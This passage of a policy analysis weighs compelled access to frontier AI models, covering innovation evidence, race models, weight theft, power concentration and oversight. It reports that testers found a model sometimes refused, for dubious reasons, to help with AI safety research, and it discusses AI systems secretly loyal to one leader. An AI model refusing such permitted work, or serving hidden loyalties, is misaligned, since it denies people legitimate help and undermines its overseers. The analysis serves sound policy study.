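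The increase was largest in fields that previously had little competition, which suggests that the threat of new rivals pushed German firms to invent more. But its size is uncertain. For firms whose own patents Americans had licensed, *Compulsory licensing and innovation* (2017) puts the increase at 30%, down from 91% in the draft. Patenting may also have been growing slightly faster in the licensed fields before 1918.

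This is the best evidence that compelled sharing need not discourage the owner. However, the German firms lost only their American patents and kept their German ones. The confiscation was also a single wartime event, and the firms soon returned to the American market and began patenting there again. They could reasonably hope to keep the profits from their next invention, whereas an AI developer under a permanent access duty would know in advance that it must share its next model too.

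### Telephone lines and investment

Telephone regulation is closer to a permanent duty to share. From around 2000, European countries made former telephone monopolies rent out the lines into people's homes at regulated prices, a policy called unbundling. *Regulation and Investment in Network Industries* (Grajek and Röller, 2012) covers more than 70 operators in 20 countries over ten years. It estimates that stronger access rules left the former monopolies with about €1.1 billion less infrastructure per country, while new companies together had about €444 million more. Across the EU, the estimated net loss was €16.4 billion, or nearly 23% of the total infrastructure stock.

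New companies invested more in total because there were more of them, but each invested less. This fits the free-riding argument, since a company that can rent a network has less reason to build one. Grajek and Röller also found that regulators made access easier where the former monopoly had invested more. An AI law that applied only to the leading developer would penalise success in much the same way.

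Deutsche Telekom, one of the former monopolies, helped fund the study. The negative effect appears only when the model accounts for how regulators react to investment. The study measured investment, not prices or the quality of service, so customers could have been better off even if investment fell.

*Unbundling the incumbent* (Nardotto, Valletti and Verboven, 2014) examined broadband uptake and speed in Britain, using records from BT's local telephone exchanges for 2005–2009 and about a million speed tests. Orange, one of BT's competitors, sponsors the university chair that helped fund the study. In the early years, more households had broadband where competitors had rented BT's lines, but this effect disappeared as the market matured. Competitors that installed their own equipment in the exchanges offered connections 18.6% faster than BT's, while those that resold BT's service offered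 connections 16.9% slower. BT's own connections were no faster where it faced these competitors.

An API customer is more like the resellers, while a laboratory that has the model's weights is more like a company with its own equipment. Nardotto and colleagues also found that the separate cable network, which never had to share its lines, was about 76% faster than BT. A rival with its own frontier model may likewise serve customers better than one that depends on another developer's model.

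But telephone lines last for decades, and laying a second line to every home would usually be wasteful. A frontier model is out of date within months, and several companies have already built one. A developer that loses the profits from one model may also be unable to pay for the next, while a telephone company with lower profits still has its network.

### How a delay changes the return

A law could give the developer exclusive use of a model for some time before requiring it to share the model. All figures in the following example are invented.

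A hypothetical developer spends $2.4 billion on a model. With exclusive use, it would earn $1.6 billion in the first three months, then $0.8 billion, $0.4 billion and $0.2 billion in the next three quarters, after which the model would be worthless. Halving every three months is close to the rate at which frontier models lose market share. Once the model is shared, the developer earns half of what it would have earned with exclusive use. Its rivals together gain $2 for every $1 it loses, because several of them can use the model.

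| Delay before sharing | Developer's earnings | Return after costs | Rivals' gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1.5 billion | −$0.9 billion | $3.0 billion |
| 3 months | $2.3 billion | −$0.1 billion | $1.4 billion |
| 6 months | $2.7 billion | $0.3 billion | $0.6 billion |
| 9 months | $2.9 billion | $0.5 billion | $0.2 billion |
| No sharing | $3.0 billion | $0.6 billion | None |

Unless it were paid for sharing, the developer would not build a model that it had to share within three months. If it could wait six months, it would still make a profit, but rivals would get only a fifth of the benefit of immediate access, and the developer might already have replaced the model by then.

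A fee could help more than a longer delay. If rivals had access after three months and paid $200 million between them, the developer would make a $100 million profit and the rivals would still gain $1.2 billion. With immediate access, the fee would have to exceed $900 million for the developer to profit. Rivals could afford that in this example. But if competition drove down prices and they gained only 50 cents for every dollar the developer lost, their total gain would be $750 million, too little to cover the fee, and their customers would get much of the benefit.

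The example leaves out the model's value for building its successor. Including that would increase both the developer's loss from sharing and the rivals' gain.

### Whether rivals have other suppliers

Supporters of access answer the incentive argument by saying that a developer already holds back innovation when it withholds a general research tool. Refusing to help with a rival laboratory's AI research could slow almost everything the laboratory does, whereas refusing to license one component slows only the products that need it.

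Some patent research supports this reply. *Patents, Freedom to Operate, and Follow-on Innovation* finds that when patents on valuable inventions lose their legal force, most of the additional high-value innovation comes in the owner's own market. The paper's explanation is that owners won't license valuable technology to competitors because competition would erode their profits. Bell's competitors had no comparable gain in telephone equipment, probably because they could not reach Bell's customers.

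Opponents of compelled sharing answer that AI companies still compete hard, so one developer's refusal to share a model cannot stop progress. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence Markets* (2026) reports that the number of developers offering the best performance available at some price rose from two to eight in three years. It also reports that the number of developers of language models for tasks such as reasoning and coding rose from nine in January 2024 to 47 in April 2026.

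Silicon Continent's *Three theses on AI value capture* argues that open-weight models also limit what the leading companies can charge. It lists MiniMax M2.5, a widely used Chinese model, at $1.15 per million output tokens, compared with $25 for Claude Opus 4.6.

These figures overstate the choice available to a research laboratory. A model can offer the best performance at a low price and still be too weak for the laboratory's work. The OECD itself calls the market highly oligopolistic. OpenAI can use its own models if Anthropic refuses to supply it, but competing-use clauses may bar a well-funded newcomer from using any strong closed model. An access duty would probably do more for innovation by helping newcomers than by helping the leaders share with one another.

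### How developers might respond

Owners can also change their behaviour to avoid a duty to share. In early 1955 Bell, expecting the settlement, began delaying its patent applications, apparently so that the patents would be granted after the cut-off date and earn royalties. An AI developer could likewise delay a release or keep its best model for internal use.

Recent economic models of AI also allow for such reactions. In *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025), a developer chooses both its price and how open to make its model. Openness makes the model cheaper for application companies to adapt, but it can also make competing models easier to use. A developer required to be more open might therefore raise its price, and one whose price was capped might share less information.

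*Competing for the Future of AI* (Jamison and Yu, 2026) estimates that the immediate benefits of openness cover less than half of its immediate costs, so developers that open their models must expect later rewards. If a law reduced those rewards, some developers might voluntarily share less. In both papers, the users are companies building applications, not laboratories that would use a model to train its successor.

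The effect on investment also depends on where developers make their money. AI as Normal Technology's *Up the Stack* argues that lasting profits are more likely to come from business products that customers find hard to leave than from models. If so, supplying a rival laboratory through an API might cost a developer less than expected. A duty to treat competing applications equally could cost more, because it would affect the products that bring in those profits.

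A government could also pay for access instead of compelling it. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* finds that a small subsidy for an application company's use of a model can benefit that company, consumers and both competing developers. Grants for API use could help universities in the same way without reducing developers' returns. Grants would not help a rival that the developer refuses to serve, and while chips are scarce, some of the money might just push up prices.

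## Whether compelled sharing would make AI development safer

Sharing that speeds up innovation could still do harm if faster AI research is dangerous. In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic warned that it might already be helping other developers build equally risky systems "without necessarily having commensurate safeguards". Competitors could distil its models, learn its methods from leaks or by studying its products, or benefit from the investment that its commercial success attracts. The warning was not about compulsory sharing, but an access duty would require Anthropic to provide much of the help it worries about giving unintentionally.

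### Less careful developers

Faster development leaves less time for safety research. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues that racing shortens the period in which researchers can study models at each level of ability. If the field passes through a level in six months instead of twelve, researchers have half as long to learn how to control models at that level, and they start on the next one knowing less.

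Anthropic considers it unclear whether acceleration increases or reduces risk overall. It notes in its report that faster progress gives governments less time to regulate, but may preserve democracies' lead over authoritarian states. Faster progress might also bring advanced AI sooner, when there is less computing hardware; if it arrived later, with more hardware available, the progress that followed would be even more abrupt. Preserving democracies' lead is a reason to refuse to share a model with a careful American rival only if the model is likely to leak abroad.

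Refusing to share also does not slow the leader. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed Model 2, an internal model it said it had no plans to release. SiliconANGLE reports that staff use it heavily to write software, generate training data and automate other engineering. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) notes that Model 2 scored 62.8% on a test of how well a model can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5, and suggests that fear of accelerating others could be one reason to withhold it. But Anthropic was not slowing development broadly, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

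Withholding Model 2 slows only the developers that don't have it, so it would not remove the danger if faster research is dangerous whoever does it. The case for refusing a particular rival therefore depends mostly on whether its safeguards are worse than Anthropic's. A law that required sharing only with rivals that met a safety standard would address the risk of careless recipients, but the field as a whole would still move faster.

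Sharing would also make more laboratories depend on the same model. If they all used Claude to build their next models, one undetected flaw in Claude could affect all of those models. Laboratories that rely on their own models are less likely to make the same mistake at the same time.

### Theft and misuse

A recipient of weights can remove protections the developer built in. Anthropic left some material out of Claude Opus 4.6's training data to limit dangerous abilities, and it thinks a sophisticated attacker who had the weights could plausibly undo this with further training. Anthropic recommends security roughly at RAND's Security Level 4 for models that could significantly help moderately resourced groups, such as teams with expert backing, create new chemical or biological weapons. RAND, a research institute, designed that level to withstand most operations by the most capable state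 hackers, and few university groups or start-ups could meet it.

Each additional copy of the weights also gives thieves another target. Suppose, for illustration, that each organisation holding the weights has an independent 5% chance of having them stolen in a given year. The chance of at least one theft is then 5% with one holder and about 19% with four (1 − 0.95^4). It is higher still if the new holders have weaker security than the developer.

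Supervised API use creates no extra copies of a model, but supervision can fail. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's filters against biological weapons did not run on the platforms it uses to collect human feedback. About 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges. An access duty could create more such special channels, and a provider could forget a safeguard on any of them. Still, a provider that discovers a gap can close it for every user at once. It can't do that for weights running on someone else's computers, so the security objection is much stronger against a duty to transfer weights.

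### Whether a leader would slow down

Defenders of exclusive access also argue that a developer with a clear lead has time to be careful. A developer six months ahead could spend four of those months on extra safety tests and still release first. If it had to share its models, its rivals might catch up while it was testing.

A developer with a lead can make such a delay without falling behind, but it may prefer to use the time to get further ahead. Promises to slow down can also change. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its own set of safety rules, used to commit the company to measures to reduce its models' risks regardless of what other developers did. In the third version, Anthropic abandoned that approach because the overall risk depends on several developers, which it called a collective action problem. It now lists its recommendations for the whole industry separately and says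 it "cannot commit" to following them alone.

This explanation partly supports the argument for a lead, since a company with no close rival would have less reason to fear being overtaken. But nobody has said how large the lead would have to be. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* quotes Anthropic as saying that slowing development, if it could be done effectively, "would likely be a good thing". A legislature could test that intention by letting a developer keep a model to itself only while the developer kept its own research to an agreed pace.

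*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that watch each other and can change speed at any time. In one example, a company with a small lead faces a rival that will never slow down. The leader earns slightly more by racing (0.345 units) than by slowing until the rival catches up (0.340 units). With the same lead, it slows down if it expects the rival to slow down too once they are level.

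One company's restraint may also achieve little. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three laboratories during the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. When all three race, they spend half their computing power on making models more capable, and the chance of catastrophe is 75%, a figure taken from another group's illustrative scenario. If one laboratory cuts its share almost to zero, the others reduce theirs only to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57%. If all three cut their shares almost to zero, it falls to 6%.

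### When a smaller lead is more dangerous

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model in which narrowing the leader's advantage makes disaster more likely. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, because precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. If that team chose a safety level of 0.4, it has a 40% chance of success and a 60% chance of causing a disaster.

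In the model, teams also differ in enmity, which is how much they mind losing. A team with an enmity of 0 is as happy for a rival to succeed as to succeed itself, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that every team knows every team's capability, the leader is 0.4 ahead, and enmity is 1. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5, the second team could win by cutting its own safety to just under 0.1. It would then have a nearly 10% chance of success, which it prefers to letting the leader win. The leader therefore lowers its safety to 0.4. To win now, the second team would have to take no precautions, which would guarantee a disaster, so it has nothing to gain by trying.

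In general, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. The table applies this formula to four cases.

| Leader's advantage | Enmity | Leader's safety level | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.8 | 20% |

Sharing that halves the lead and changes nothing else raises the chance of disaster from 60% to 80%. But Armstrong and colleagues also list sharing technology as a way to reduce enmity. If enmity also halves, the chance of disaster stays at 60%, and if enmity falls further, the chance drops below that. Companies that share willingly might come to trust each other, but having to hand over its best model after losing a lawsuit probably won't reduce a company's enmity towards the winner.

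An access duty could also bring more teams into the race. In a model where no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, and capabilities range from 0 to 1, the chance of disaster rises from 50% with two teams to 67% with three if each team considers a rival's win as bad as a disaster.

### Sharing in exchange for restraint

Sharing can make a race safer if the recipient stops racing in return. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a preliminary paper about competition between states, models such a bargain. In the model, two states do research that produces useful discoveries, occasional accidents that harm both, and eventually a transformative AI that brings a large prize to whichever state builds it first.

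Under the bargain, the trailing state stops its research. Each time the leader discovers something new, it hands over one older discovery, so the gap between them stays the same. The leader is then certain to finish first, the other state gets useful technology without paying to develop it, and both suffer fewer accidents. If either breaks the bargain, they go back to racing.

Whether a leading state and its rival would both accept a bargain, in which the leader shares knowledge and the rival stops racing, depends on how far behind the rival is. In one numerical case, Stafford and Trager find that both prefer the bargain only when the rival is two discoveries behind. A rival only one discovery behind prefers to race because it has a good chance of winning. If the rival is three or more behind, the leader prefers to keep its knowledge because it has little to fear. The range differs under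 other assumptions. If small advances are worth little, a rival that is far enough behind gives up whether or not the leader shares anything.

Paying the other state to stay out of the race would not work as well, because the leader would have no reason to keep paying once it was far ahead. If the leader shares technology instead, the other state keeps pace and can credibly threaten to start racing again. The model for this exchange is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them in return for help with civilian nuclear power.

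An unconditional access duty would remove a rival's reason for restraint, because the rival would get the model whether or not it kept racing. The leader in the bargain also keeps its newest discoveries, whereas a duty covering the newest research-accelerating model would give the rival what it needs to catch up. A better design would give a laboratory access only while it kept its own training runs below a set size. Two companies that agreed to this privately might break competition law, so a government would probably have to set or approve the terms.

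### Why the race models disagree

In *Racing to the Precipice*, teams keep competing after the gap narrows, so the leader has to take more risks to stay ahead. In *The IAEA Solution*, the recipient stops competing in exchange for what it receives. Most access duties in the laws and proposals discussed so far would not require recipients to stop competing, so *Racing to the Precipice* is the better guide to them.

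Gan's third result assumes much more complete sharing. If every laboratory immediately published every finding about capabilities, none could get ahead, and each would bear the full risk created by its own research. They would then choose to slow down to the pace that best served them as a group. The dangerous period would last 69 months instead of 18, and the chance of catastrophe would be about 6%.

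Gan notes that publication in practice falls short of this, because laboratories publish late, keep some research private, and cannot stop foreign rivals from reading what they publish. Access to a finished model falls even shorter, because a rival could use Claude for its own secret research and still hope to win. A duty to share might also turn more companies into serious competitors. In Gan's baseline, the chance of catastrophe rises from 53% with two racing laboratories to 75% with three and 81% with four.

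These percentages come from assumed values, so they show whether a change raises or lowers the risk, but not how dangerous AI research is today. The models also leave out much that would matter in practice. For example, Armstrong and colleagues assume that careless teams always gain speed, but an AI model that its makers cannot control may be worse at research.

### Concentration of power

The strongest safety argument for wider access concerns the risk that people abuse a powerful AI even if it works as intended. Anthropic's Risk Report acknowledges that automated research under human control could disrupt the balance of power within and between nations.

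*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a report from the research group Forethought, explains how AI could help someone seize power illegally. Such a person normally needs the cooperation of soldiers, officials and engineers, who can refuse. AI systems that do these people's work could remove that check. The danger is greatest if the systems are loyal to one leader, openly or in secret, or if only a few people can use abilities such as hacking and weapons design. A company that automates its own research could gain those abilities well before anyone else. The report recommends that several independent groups have access to powerful systems, and that outsiders audit the systems for secret loyalties.

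A duty to share access would address only the risk that one developer has abilities others lack. If a model were secretly loyal to its maker, supplying it to every rival and government department would extend the maker's influence. API access is also a weak defence against the company that provides it, because the company can read the requests and close the accounts in a crisis. A copy of the weights would make the recipient independent of the company, but would also create the greatest risk of theft.

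The effect on safety also depends on who receives access. If Anthropic had to supply three other AI companies, four sets of executives would have the model instead of one. They could watch and resist one another, but there would also be more groups that might misuse it. Giving access to courts, legislatures and election authorities would add a more useful check, because their job is to restrain other people's power. They would mainly need defensive help, such as finding weaknesses in their own computer systems, and would have little use for a model that writes pretraining code.

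### Oversight and disclosure

Governments could instead require developers to disclose their internal models and let outsiders inspect them. Inspection doesn't give rivals a faster way to build AI, and it can cover models that customers will never use. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that racing encourages secrecy and makes public debate about the risks harder, a problem that inspection also addresses.

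Current disclosure is slow. Anthropic (2026) proposed in June that developers publish a risk report at least every six months. A company could release two more models in that time at the recent average of 77 days between Fable releases. Mowshowitz points out that the August report, which revealed Model 2, covered events only up to July 15. A law could require developers to notify a regulator within days of a model reaching a set level of internal use.

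Outside review can improve what companies disclose. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* concludes that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automated research. METR thought a staff survey provided little evidence, partly because of its small sample and Anthropic's framing. But the review covered only Opus 4.6 and weaker models. When METR (2026) published it in May, partners in Project Glasswing were already using the stronger Mythos Preview.

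The most prominent recent agreement on oversight places lighter demands on developers. On September 29, 2026, the three leading developers joined Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia in signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up part of its terms as "police yourselves". Gan notes that the accord sets no penalties and no limits on speed, and does not require companies to publish audit results.

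Researchers disagree about whether a race is safer when rivals know more about each other. In the example with two teams at full enmity, the model by Armstrong and colleagues gives a 50% chance of disaster when nobody knows anyone's capability and 67% when everybody does. A team that knows a rival is close has more reason to neglect safety. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) find that states compete less when they learn they are far apart but take more risks when they learn they are close.

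Fudenberg and Koh reach a more favourable conclusion because the companies in their model can respond to what they see. If internal models stay hidden for longer, a company that breaks an agreement to slow down can build a larger lead before its rival notices. Disclosure therefore makes cheating less rewarding. In *Racing to the Precipice*, by contrast, each team chooses its safety level only once, so disclosure can't help sustain an agreement.

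A government could reduce the risk of provoking rivals by receiving detailed information in confidence and publishing only a summary. If developers had agreed to slow down, it could tell each of them whether the others were complying without revealing anyone's methods. Inspectors would also need some access to the models, because a developer's description may be wrong or incomplete.

### Access for safety researchers

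Outside researchers can find problems that developers miss. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, testers at the UK AI Security Institute found that it sometimes refused, for dubious reasons, to take part in AI safety research. The February report acknowledges that Anthropic had not found this itself. Outside researchers can't find such problems in a model like Model 2 unless the company lets them test it.

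Models that are capable enough to be informative but not yet very dangerous are especially useful for safety research, as Anthropic itself argues in explaining the downsides of acceleration. If the best of these models stay inside the company, outsiders must study weaker ones and hope their results apply to the stronger ones. Fable's filter on AI research adds to this problem.

Existing schemes cover some of this work. Anthropic's vetting programmes serve biology and cybersecurity, while METR's reviews and the EU's voluntary code mostly serve people who test models for danger. Some outside organisations test versions of Anthropic's unreleased models that have weaker cybersecurity safeguards. A group that wants to try a new way of training a safer model has fewer options.

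A duty to share only with safety researchers would mostly avoid the acceleration objection, because academic groups have so little computing power. Under Kwa's formula, even with full use of the model, a group with 1% of Anthropic's computing power and equally good staff would work at about 22% of Anthropic's pace without AI help (1.77 × 0.01^0.45). The leader's advantage over its main rivals would hardly change, so the danger that Armstrong and colleagues describe would not grow much.

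Some acceleration would remain, because a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it a better research assistant, and rivals can read the published results. Many safety researchers also work for rival developers. The law could let these researchers use the model only to test it for danger. Anthropic said it would still allow OpenAI similar testing after cutting off its other use of Claude. Independent groups could be allowed to do more if they did not work for a developer and kept their training runs small.

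Security problems would remain, since even vetted testers can cause accidents. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* explains that, after incidents in outside organisations' computing environments, the company asked every organisation testing unreleased models with reduced cybersecurity safeguards to commit to a set of practices. It would be safer for researchers to run their experiments on the developer's machines. They could send in code that retrains the model or examines its internal calculations, and receive the results without holding the weights. This would use some of the developer's computing power and staff time, so a government might have to pay for it.

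An independent body should choose the researchers, because a developer could otherwise favour groups that were unlikely to criticise it. The duty to share should begin when a model enters wide internal use, or it would miss the models that outsiders know least about. Researchers would need a right to publish after a short security review. If a paper described a serious weakness, the developer might ask for more time to fix it, and the independent body could decide how much time was needed.
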